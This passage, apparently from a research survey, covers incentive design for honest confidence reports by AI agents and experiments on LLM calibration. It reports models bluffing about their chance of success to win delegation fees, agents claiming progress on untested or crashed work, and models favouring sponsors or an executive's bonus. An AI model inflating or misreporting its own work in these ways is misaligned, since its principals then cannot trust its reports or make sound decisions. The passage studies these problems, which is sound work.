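The agent in the bug example cares which fix the engineer chooses only because the choice affects its score. Boutilier studies an expert with a further interest in the decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor sees the weather either way, so she can score the forecast whatever she decides, but scoring it is not enough to keep the forecaster honest.

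Suppose she rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%, and the rental is worth 0.04 to the forecaster on the scale of the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 40% loses 0.01 in expected score by saying 50%, but gains 0.04 from the rental. The forecaster benefits from saying 50% for any belief between 30% and 50%.

Boutilier solves this by deducting the expert's benefit from the score. If the mayor subtracts 0.04 whenever she rents the hall, the forecaster no longer gains from the rental and can only lose by misreporting. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal in this setting is a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. The mayor doesn't need to reveal her threshold in advance, as long as the forecaster can later verify which decision she took.

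The mayor needs to know only roughly how much the rental is worth to the forecaster. If she deducts 0.03 instead of 0.04, the remaining 0.01 makes it worthwhile to lie by at most 10 percentage points. Only a forecaster with a belief between 40% and 50% will misreport, and in that range the mayor is fairly close to indifferent between park and hall. The forecaster may also refuse to take part if the deduction is large, which is a harder problem. To guarantee participation, the mayor may have to offer as much as the forecaster has at stake in the decision. Boutilier therefore advises principals to consult experts whose interests match their own or are small in comparison.

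### Why the best approval rule makes agents exaggerate

The principal of an AI agent often can't adjust the payment, because the developer fixed the reward for accuracy during training and the agent has no money to deduct from. She can then choose only the approval rule. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) ask how well she can do with that alone.

In their model, the agent knows its success probability *p* and reports *r*, and the principal then approves its action with probability *q*(*r*). She announces the rule *q* in advance. Under the Brier score, the agent chooses its report to maximise

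γ*q*(*r*) − β(*r* − *p*)²,

where γ is the value of approval to the agent and β is the weight it puts on accuracy. Only the ratio γ/β matters. This is the agent's price of approval: the largest expected loss of accuracy it would accept in exchange for certain approval.

The principal wants to approve exactly those agents whose *p* is above her break-even point. For the engineer with the feature requests, that point is her threshold of 0.8. In Lovén and Tarkoma's own example, the break-even point is 0.4 and the price of approval is 0.09.

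An agent exaggerates as soon as a higher report improves its chance of approval. If that chance rises one for one with the report, adding 0.01 to an honest report raises the agent's expected gain from approval by 0.0009 and lowers its expected accuracy payment by only 0.0001. The agent does best by reporting 0.045 above the truth, where the gain from exaggerating slightly more equals the loss. Every agent adds the same amount (apart from those that reach 100%), so the principal can subtract it and recover *p*. But approving agents this way leads to bad decisions. The principal approves an agent with *p* = 0.3 in 34.5% of cases and refuses one with *p* = 0.9 in 5.5%.

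Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule, in which approval rises at a constant rate, can be optimal, provided the price of approval isn't too high. The principal wants to approve nothing below her break-even point and everything above it, which a straight line can't do. Only a rule that ignores the report keeps every agent honest, and such a rule can't separate good agents from bad ones. So a principal who uses the approval rule to sort agents will cause some of them to misreport, even if she chooses the best possible rule.

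### A raised bar sorts agents correctly

A principal who took reports at face value would approve every report of at least 0.4. Agents with *p* between 0.1 and 0.4 would then claim 0.4, since the lie costs them at most 0.3² = 0.09. If *p* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, these wrong approvals lose her a quarter of what she would gain, compared with approving no one, by approving only agents whose *p* is at least 0.4.

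She can fix this by raising the bar until lying is barely worthwhile for an agent exactly at her break-even point, *p* = 0.4. That agent will accept a loss of up to 0.09, which lets it exaggerate by 0.3, so the bar should be 0.7.

| Success probability | Cost of reporting 0.7 | What the agent reports | Principal's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | Refuse |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.3 | Refuse |
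| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.4 or 0.7 (indifferent) | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.7 | Approve |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.7 | Approve |
| 0.8 | No need to lie | 0.8 | Approve |

An agent with *p* = 0.5 gives up 0.04 of accuracy to win approval worth 0.09. An agent with *p* = 0.3 would have to give up 0.16, so it reports truthfully and accepts the refusal. The principal approves every agent above 0.4 and none below it, exactly as she would if she could see *p*.

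Under the Brier score, the bar is always the break-even point plus the square root of the price of approval. Other strictly proper scores penalize the same lie differently, so they need a different bar, but Lovén and Tarkoma show that each score has a bar that sorts agents perfectly. For one score that punishes large exaggerations more heavily, the right bar is 0.622. Keeping it at 0.7 would refuse some agents that deserve approval and lose about 2% of the gain from perfect sorting.

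The principal can use the same bar however common good agents are, because the cost of lying separates good agents from the rest. In *The Confidence Game*, by contrast, the reliability of a high-confidence report depended on the mix of agents that sent it.

She also doesn't need a sharp cutoff, which might be hard to apply in practice. She could refuse all reports up to 0.55 and then increase the chance of approval linearly, reaching certainty at 0.7. Agents would send the same reports as before. A more gradual rise would make some agents just above 0.4 report below the bar, but small departures do little harm. If the steepest part of the rule is 10% less steep than it should be, the loss can be below 0.02% of the gain from perfect sorting.

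### What the reports still mean

The decisions are right, but some reports are too high. Every agent with *p* between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7, while all other agents report honestly. If all values of *p* are equally likely, only 55% of the agents that report 0.7 will succeed.

Whether this matters depends on who else uses the number. Lovén and Tarkoma distinguish approval gates, where the principal discards the report once she has decided, from cases where someone acts on the figure itself. A clinician reading a triage score and an insurer setting a premium both need the actual probability. Averaging several inflated forecasts doesn't remove the inflation. If the engineer approves a change at 0.7 and her manager then plans a launch around a 70% chance of success, the approval may be sound while the launch plan is too optimistic.

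### What the principal must know

To set the bar, the principal has to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. Suppose she wants to approve agents with *p* of at least 0.4, assumes this value is 0.09, and sets the bar at 0.7. If the true value is 0.16, agents will exaggerate by up to 0.4, and she will approve some with *p* as low as 0.3. If it is 0.04, they will exaggerate by at most 0.2, and she will wrongly refuse those with *p* between 0.4 and 0.5. For a language model, the value depends on how much its training rewarded getting permission to act relative to accuracy, which a customer can't observe and even the developer may not know precisely. A developer can lower it by rewarding accuracy more heavily. At a value of 0.01, the principal can set the bar at 0.5, and no agent exaggerates by more than 0.1.

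The bar also relies on agents exaggerating whenever it benefits them. An agent that always reports honestly and has *p* = 0.5 would report 0.5 and fail to clear a bar of 0.7. If all agents were honest, the principal would lose a quarter of the gain from perfect sorting with the raised bar, as much as she loses with the naive bar of 0.4 when all of them are strategic. If half are honest and she can't tell which, the best single cutoff is 0.55, which still loses about 6%. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, because there is only weak evidence that they shade their reports in this calculated way. Some models in the cheap-talk experiments just added their bias to the truth.

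Lovén and Tarkoma also assume that the principal scores every report, including those of agents she refuses. This is reasonable if refusal means a human checks the agent's action before it runs, since the principal may still learn the outcome. It doesn't hold for the engineer, who sees outcomes only for the features she delegates. The model covers a single decision, so the agent has no future work to lose.

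### When approval is worth too much

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for exaggerating is limited because an agent can't report more than 100%. If the principal's break-even point is 0.4, an agent with that level of confidence loses at most 0.6² = 0.36. For the engineer, with a break-even point of 0.8, the limit is only 0.04. If the agent gains 0.09 when the principal acts, even requiring a report of 100% would let through agents with *p* as low as 0.7. The higher the break-even point, the smaller the gain needed to make exaggeration worthwhile, and at 0.95 the limit is 0.0025.

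The principal can still sort the agents by making approval less likely. If she refuses every report below 100% and approves only four ninths of those at 100%, the expected value of claiming 100% falls from 0.09 to 0.04. Agents below 0.8 then report honestly, and those above 0.8 claim 100%. Because she approves only four ninths of the agents above 0.8, she gets 44% of the benefit of perfect sorting. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this is the best she can do if she refuses all agents below her break-even point. They leave open whether she could do better by accepting some bad approvals.

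The log score avoids the problem in theory because its penalty for a lie has no limit. At a price of 0.09 on the log score's own scale, the engineer's bar would be about 0.93. But this works only if the agent faces unlimited penalties, and a vendor that pays them on its agent's behalf would presumably insist on a cap.

### Ways to restore honest reports

Compensation is the most direct way to deal with an agent that values approval. Lovén and Tarkoma show that honesty is optimal for the agent if the principal charges it exactly the value of approval each time it approves. In their example, an agent with confidence 0.5 would report 0.5, pay 0.09 and be approved, because the bar is set at 0.4. The charge improves the principal's decisions only when the agent values approval too much for any raised bar to work. Otherwise, its only benefit is honest reports. A language model can't pay such a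 charge, but its vendor could. The charge would have to cancel the vendor's profit from each approved task, so that the vendor earned money only from accuracy.

Randomised decisions solve a different problem, which is that some forecasts are never tested. The engineer could occasionally let the agent attempt a request that she would normally do herself, and weight its score accordingly. This would also show her how well the agent does on requests it rates as doubtful. The agent's preference for approval would still give it a reason to inflate its report, because a higher report would make approval more likely.

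Several proposals aim for the same benefit without deliberately taking bad options. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking experts to forecast an observable proxy for each option's consequences. For instance, a coding agent could forecast whether each of two fixes will pass a set of tests. The engineer could then run the tests on both, score both forecasts, and always pick the better fix. The method is only as good as the proxy, and a fix that passes the tests may still fail in production.

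Using several agents can also help. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), the agents report at the same time without seeing one another's reports. No agent knows which decision will follow, so each has to take every forecast seriously, and the principal doesn't need to randomise. Rubi Hudson has proposed making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one gains only what another loses, to remove the incentive to steer the principal towards predictable options. Neither approach removes an agent's incentive to get its own work approved. Comparing agents may not expose exaggeration either. Lovén and Tarkoma note that if all the agents inflate by the same amount, their reports look like honest reports about an easier task. A cluster of reports exactly at the bar can reveal the inflation. Copies of the same model seem especially likely to inflate together.

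All of these schemes need a judgement of success that the agent can't influence. Della Penna (2026) argues in *Beyond Self-Resolution* that advice should affect the principal's decision but not the verdict that determines the adviser's pay. A coding agent that writes its own tests influences both. In this analysis, the adviser has no incentive to lie if an honest report earns more than a dishonest one by a margin greater than the adviser's stake in the decision plus 2*L*ε, which accounts for the adviser's influence on the verdict. Here *L* is the most that the verdict can change the payment, and ε is the most that the report can change the probability of any verdict.

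Raising the payment can outweigh the agent's interest in the decision, but not its influence over the verdict. Suppose an honest report earns 20% of the maximum payment more than a dishonest one. If the agent can shift the verdict by 5 percentage points, that influence cancels half of the advantage, and a large enough payment can still make the remaining half exceed any fixed interest in the decision. At 10 points, the influence cancels the whole advantage, and raising the payment doesn't help because it increases the advantage and the gain from influence equally. The engineer would do better to spend the money on tests that the agent can neither write nor see.

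## Experiments that ask models how sure they are

The simplest way to study an agent's confidence is to ask how confident it is. Researchers give a model questions or tasks they can grade, have it state how likely it is to be right, and compare these estimates with the results. In most of these experiments, the model gains nothing by reporting its confidence accurately or by inflating it.

### How researchers ask

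In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. Some replies contained no usable answer, often because the model refused to quote a copyrighted book. The researchers scored these as random guesses at 25% confidence, since dropping them would have favored models that refuse the hardest questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues had no rule for scoring replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", so they left out 54 such replies, though a principal reading ordinary text would have found them quite useful.

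The wording of the request matters, but its effect is limited. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared several prompts on models of that time: a plain request, a request to reason first, a request for several guesses with a probability for each, and a fresh chat in which the model judged its own finished answer. No prompt was consistently best. Under the plain request, models mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and GPT-4's AUROC averaged only 0.627. Better prompts reduced calibration error more than they improved discrimination between right and wrong answers. For example, when GPT-4 reasoned first on school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but its stated confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

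The scale used to report confidence affects the results too. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for their confidence both as a number and as a label from a ten-step verbal scale. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 31B answered "100" more than 98% of the time, so its numbers varied too little to analyse, but its choice of label still helped predict what it did later.

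A reasoning model asked to estimate its chance of success before starting a short task can solve the task in its hidden reasoning and then base its estimate on the finished solution. Barkan, Black and Sourbut therefore switched reasoning off when they asked models to predict their success on short programming tasks.

### Where current models stand

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But such a gap depends on the questions. The same models were overconfident on hard logic problems and mostly underconfident on easy science questions.

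Michael and colleagues varied only the difficulty of the task by asking models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for each guess, so the researchers could check each stated probability individually instead of waiting for a batch of outcomes. On average, the models stated 34% for a margin of one year, when the actual probability was 10%, and 81% for a margin of 20 years, when it was 92%.

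People show the same pattern, and it can arise without any wish to impress. If confidence responds only partly to difficulty, it falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier. The engineer therefore can't measure an agent's overconfidence on one kind of work and subtract the same amount from its confidence on every other kind.

Reasoning models did much better on this test. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, against 0.48 for the other models. They also rounded less, giving a multiple of five 61% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. However, the models had help that they wouldn't get with a feature request, because the margin in each question shows how hard the question is.

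Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for random answers at 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

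The top-scoring models did distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, and if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143. Some of the distinctions were easy, though, because a quarter of the questions were about things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can recognise such a question even if it can't spot a flaw in its own reasoning.

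*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers newer models that answered questions from evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. When the evidence was buried, it stated confidence below 90% for only five of 123 answers, four of which were wrong. It stated 90% or more for another 22 wrong answers. Low stated confidence from this model is therefore a useful warning, but most of its wrong answers come with high stated confidence. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

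A model may abandon a right answer under pressure even when its stated confidence is informative. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence when it was right, but it was extremely susceptible to users who flatly contradicted it.

### Agents predicting their own success

The engineer wants to know about whole tasks, which can fail in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software tasks that required changes to about four files on average. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it. It gave one estimate before the work started, when it had seen only the task and the existing code, and another after reviewing the finished change. In another version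 of the review, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate before | Estimate after | After looking for bugs | AUROC (before / after / bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

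All nine averages are far too high. Surprisingly, the estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change makes the reviewer more confident and draws attention away from what makes the task hard. On one task, involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the agent's advance estimate was 45%, on the grounds that anyone would be unlikely to find the setting's exact name without outside documentation. The reviewer was shown a tidy implementation and gave an estimate of 82%, but the change failed.

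The evidence for this advantage is only suggestive. With 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's advance estimates runs from 0.50 to 0.75. The advance estimates were also not better calibrated for every model; Gemini's averaged 99%.

Looking for bugs lowered every model's estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell by almost the same amount on successful changes (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points), so the bug hunt added no information about which changes would fail. Rescaling its ordinary estimates to fit past results would have calibrated them far better than the bug hunt did. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests that these two models found some real faults, though the differences between successes and failures aren't statistically significant. In one case,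 a standard review gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another function would still drop the new field, and the fix did fail. The bug hunt also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

Even these improved estimates would have served the engineer worse than the agent's overall success rate. If she had assumed that GPT-5.2-Codex had a 35% chance of success on every task, which is its overall rate, her Brier score would have been 0.23, compared with 0.31 for the bug-hunting reviews. The same comparison gives 0.20 and 0.26 for Claude, and 0.17 and 0.51 for Gemini.

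Experiments have produced conflicting results on how confidence changes during a task. Kaddour and colleagues also had agents judge unfinished attempts. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The drop didn't indicate failure, since estimates fell by 46 points on attempts that went on to succeed and by 38 on those that failed. Barkan and colleagues, who asked for an estimate after every action on a different set of software tasks, found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models they tested were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent, which may have given lower estimates merely because the attempts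 were unfinished.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, report a third pattern from eight models that controlled a simulated body in household scenes. The models predicted the final result more accurately as the task went on, but they increasingly overestimated what they had achieved so far. When the researchers made an action fail silently, the models often reported progress anyway, and they often failed to notice when the researchers undid an earlier step. After such errors, the models also became more confident that the task would succeed.

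People adjust to a poor result better than chatbots do, or at least better than older ones. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and chatbots to predict their scores and then to estimate them afterwards. People lowered their estimates towards their actual scores. A version of Gemini predicted that it would identify 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.

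Some models judge their chances of success better after learning how they did on earlier tasks. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming jobs, chosen so that each model could do about half of them, and told each model the outcome of every job it accepted. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident as they received more results. Others hardly changed, and every model still predicted a success rate above 50% on the ninth job.

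### Confidence at every step

To stop a failing attempt early, a principal needs updated estimates of its chance of success while the agent works. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model say, at each step of a task in a text-based environment, how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. Hathidara shows that the obvious score for these estimates, a single AUROC calculated over all the steps from all the attempts, can be high even if the agent cannot tell how its attempt is going.

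One reason is the length of attempts. Suppose successful attempts take 10 steps and failed ones continue to a limit of 50. An agent that lowers its confidence a little at every step, whatever happens, will get a pooled AUROC of 0.9, because most steps in failed attempts come after the tenth. In recordings from three environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86. The model's own confidence scored close to chance before it was trained to predict the outcome, and between 0.68 and 0.85 afterwards.

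Differences in task difficulty can inflate the score in the same way. An agent that can tell easy tasks from hard ones could state 90% throughout each easy task and 10% throughout each hard one. It would score well without ever noticing that an attempt had gone wrong.

Hathidara's remedy is to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. In live tests on simulated household tasks, training raised the pooled AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Most of the gain came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. There was no detectable improvement in telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, although in a second environment training did improve this early in the attempt. Calibration error also fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but much of that drop came from learning that success was rare.

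An agent that can only rank tasks can still help the engineer decide which requests to delegate, but not when to interrupt a run. Qwen2.5-7B, the model in these tests, is far weaker than current coding agents, so its scores are a poor guide to theirs. But pooling can mislead in the same way with any agent whose failures take longer than its successes.

### Confidence nobody asked for

Principals see most of an agent's confidence in the remarks it makes while working. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) examined transcripts of agents trying to improve on published machine-learning methods. In one run, an agent whose returns were close to zero wrote that they should improve substantially. About 2,000 messages later, it wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average return was about 17 and the method it had to beat scored 3,395. The agent made both remarks after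 changing the code or launching a job, without having tested whether the change worked.

Another agent checked a log file at least six times over eight hours and noticed the file had stopped updating. It decided the output was probably delayed and kept waiting, but the training job had crashed. An engineer reading its updates would have thought the job was still running.

Garikaparthi and colleagues picked these cases from more than 35 runs and say that subtler versions were common, but they don't count them. The cases are examples of unprompted overconfidence, but they don't establish how often an optimistic remark is wrong. To measure that, someone would have to mark every claim in a transcript and check it against the state of the work when the agent made it, as Yang and colleagues could do automatically in their simulation.

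Researchers can't score a hedging word such as "probably" the way they score a number, but they can compare it with how much the model's answers vary. If a model gives a particular answer in only half of its fresh attempts, stating that answer without a hedge exaggerates the model's certainty, even if the answer is right. This comparison doesn't require an answer key, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear justified in its confidence.

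### What a stated number measures

When an agent reports 90% confidence but succeeds 60% of the time, researchers can't tell from those figures whether its internal estimate is wrong or it has a good estimate but reports a different number. It might report a different number because it reproduces the high, round numbers common in human text, or because its training rewarded it for sounding sure. Better prompts don't resolve this ambiguity either. If an agent lowers its estimate after being asked to look for bugs, it may have found a new problem rather than reported uncertainty it already had. To separate the explanations, researchers have to change the model's incentives for reporting or look for the estimate inside the model.

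Kumaran tested whether a model's stated confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence, without being told what would come next. Each model then saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a fictitious user or to say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and scale. Token probabilities, where Kumaran could get them, predicted both about equally well.

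This gap could arise even if a model's stated confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness. If the model withheld every answer below 60%, its confidence would predict its choices perfectly but its correctness only roughly. Kumaran tested this explanation on the four models that didn't reason before answering, by removing from their stated confidence everything that their token probabilities could account for. If the explanation were right, only noise should have remained. Instead, the remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (with a median AUROC of 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49).

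So part of what these models express as confidence seems to be a readiness to commit to the answer, separate from the evidence that it is correct. The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of that evidence, which is more reasonable for models that answer at once than for reasoning models, whose uncertainty may be spread over a long chain of thought. In four of seven tests on reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did. These models' choices still followed stated confidence more closely than correctness did, by about the same margin as in the other models.

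An agent's willingness to stand by its work therefore gives the engineer less information than it seems to. If the agent says "95%" and then confirms that it would submit the change, both answers probably reflect the same readiness. That readiness is somewhat informative, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, but on some question sets the difference was only a few percentage points.

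## Experiments that change what a model gains from its report

Researchers can change how a model's report is rewarded to find out whether its overconfidence comes from a poor estimate of its chances of success or from misreporting a good one. If a model has a good estimate but still misreports it when misreporting is rewarded, a poor estimate can't be the cause. Researchers have changed the reward in two ways, by describing a new one in the prompt and by training the model on one.

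### A model that earns a fee for each task

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent in their Confidence Game, where a user either pays the agent a fee to attempt a task or does the task herself. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success, 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one, and the model had to report one of these two numbers. The user should delegate only if the chance is at least 60%. The game has two rounds, and the researchers recorded the model's first-round report under 100 combinations of the user's beliefs about the agent and the weight on the current fee.

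On hard tasks, the model falsely claimed the high chance 56% of the time, while it reported 98% of easy tasks truthfully. In 75 of the 100 combinations, it made the false claim on at least half of the hard tasks.

The prompt invited this behaviour by describing the model, in capitals, as strategic rather than honest and instructing it to maximise its fees. The 56% therefore reflects the model's behaviour when assigned this role, and isn't evidence that it would bluff without being asked. A vendor could write similar instructions, though, and its customers would never see them.

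The rate also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt asked only for a report, the model bluffed on 83% of hard tasks. The 56% rate, the lowest among five prompts, comes from one that made the model first write down the fees it expected from each report. Arghal and colleagues discarded the results of a sixth prompt, which did not describe what the user wanted. With that prompt, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth.

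In many of these situations, a perfectly strategic agent would bluff more than the model did. If the user trusts the agent enough to act on a high report and the current fee outweighs the next one, the equilibrium is to bluff on every hard task, but the model bluffed on only 72%. If the next fee matters more, the equilibrium depends on the agent's reputation. Where one failure would lose the user's trust, the equilibrium rate averages 57%, and the model came close with 53% to 59%. Where the agent's reputation would survive a failure, bluffing has no penalty and the equilibrium rate is 100%, but the model bluffed on only 55% to 64%.

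The shortfall seems to come from pessimistic predictions about the user rather than reluctance to mislead her. She was certain to delegate after a high report, but the model put the chance at 68% on average. It also expected to receive less than half of the next fee when that fee was guaranteed. Its choices were consistent with these predictions, since it chose the report its own figures favoured 95% of the time. If this explanation is right, a model that predicted its users better would bluff more. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model wrote its expectations and its report in the same reply and may have fitted one to the other.

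### Questions the model has to judge for itself

No one tells a coding agent its true probability of success, so Arghal and colleagues also tested the model on multiple-choice mathematics questions. They asked each question once plainly and once inside the game, and compared the two stated confidences, for 1,088 pairs in total.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
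| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right among reports of at least 0.90 | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from lower accuracy, and Arghal and colleagues have no explanation for the drop. Accuracy still fell when they shortened the game prompt, removed its limit on output length or removed its instruction to reason first.

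The loss of discrimination between right and wrong answers matters more to a principal, because she could correct for a constant exaggeration but not for this. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers halved in the game, where 56% of reports were exactly 100%. Reports of 90% or more averaged about 98% in both settings but were much less reliable in the game.

When the model had stated less than 60% confidence in answer to the plain question, its report in the game met the user's 60% threshold 65% of the time. Some of these increases would probably occur on any second attempt, because a model's stated confidence varies between attempts and the researchers selected cases where it had been low.

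### What the bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose from the reporting in the first experiment. They modeled the user mathematically, with no human participants, as someone who updates beliefs exactly and delegates whenever that seems worthwhile.

Suppose that in a single round a finished task is worth 100 points to the user, doing it herself takes 50 points of effort, and delegating it carries a fee of 10. Compared with doing the task herself, she gains 25 points by delegating an easy one and loses 45 by delegating a hard one. If half of 100 tasks are easy and all agents are honest, she delegates only the easy ones and gains 1,250. If half of the agents are instead strategic and bluff at the measured rate, they claim high confidence on 14 of their 25 hard tasks. She loses 630 by delegating those tasks, and her total gain falls to about 610.

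Knowing about the bluffing doesn't help the user, because she can't tell the 14 bad tasks from the good ones. Tasks with high reports still succeed 70% of the time, so her best choice is to keep delegating them. If all agents were strategic, a trusting user would end up 31 worse off than with no agent at all. A sceptical user would stop delegating and avoid that loss, but would still miss the 1,250 she would have gained from honest reports.

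Over two rounds and all the combinations tested, a user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% is unrecoverable, however sceptical the user is, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. She could recover the other 29% if she learned how the agent reports and correctly estimated how common strategic and able agents are. The unrecoverable share rises from 59% when she thinks 10% of agents are honest to 95% when she thinks 90% are.

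More capable agents reduce the harm but don't remove it. If every agent is strategic, a trusting user is better off with no agent unless at least 64% of agents are the high-ability type, for which 80% of tasks are easy. Even if all agents are high-ability, she loses 36% of the gains that honest reports would bring.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. The researchers measured only the first round and assumed that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second, where about two thirds of the trusting user's loss occurs. They also assumed that low-ability agents report the way the model did when told it had high ability. When told it had low ability, the model bluffed about 11 percentage points less often. But the 68% loss came from the mildest prompt they tried, and the worst prompt raised it to 85%.

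### Other conflicts of interest

The eight models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues put in a sender's role revealed nearly everything they knew. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Confidence Game result, because revealing everything was also the best strategy for the sender in their experiment. The receiver learned how each model's messages related to the truth and corrected for the exaggeration. With a bias of 0.12, a fully revealing sender loses 0.12², or about 0.014, while a sender that uses the two broad ranges of the cheap-talk equilibrium loses about 0.050 because the receiver's guesses become less accurate. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore conclude that their result doesn't show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the sender. In the Confidence Game, bluffing does benefit the sender, because a user who sees only "high" or "low" can't subtract the exaggeration.

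*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models under operator instructions that favoured sponsored products. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored option 45% of the time. The most effective rewrite of the operator's instructions reduced this rate to 26%, but it fell to zero when the user added a short request for a comparison. GPT-4o is an old model, and a recommendation isn't a statement of confidence, but the result suggests that an incentive can change what a model volunteers without changing what it reveals when asked.

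A model can also adopt someone else's interest openly, so a reader who looks only for concealment would miss this kind of bias. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) had frontier models advise companies whose chief executive stood to gain personally from the advice. In one trial, the model calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000 in the quarter, lift operating income above a target and earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. Its reasoning also included a reminder to be objective. In some recommendations, models openly cited the bonus as a business reason, when they should have set it aside as a conflict of interest.

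### Training a model to report its chances

A prompt only describes a reward, whereas training can change how the model behaves in every later conversation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes replies that earn high rewards more likely. Developers commonly reward reasoning models only for right answers. A lucky guess then earns the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt adds nothing to the reward.

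Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to this reward. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states a confidence *q* with each answer and receives

*z* − (*q* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence costs only 0.01.

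Under the Brier score, the model does best by stating its true chance *p* of being right. The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so many questions were hard to answer from the text. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, including ones on mathematics, science and trivia.

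| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
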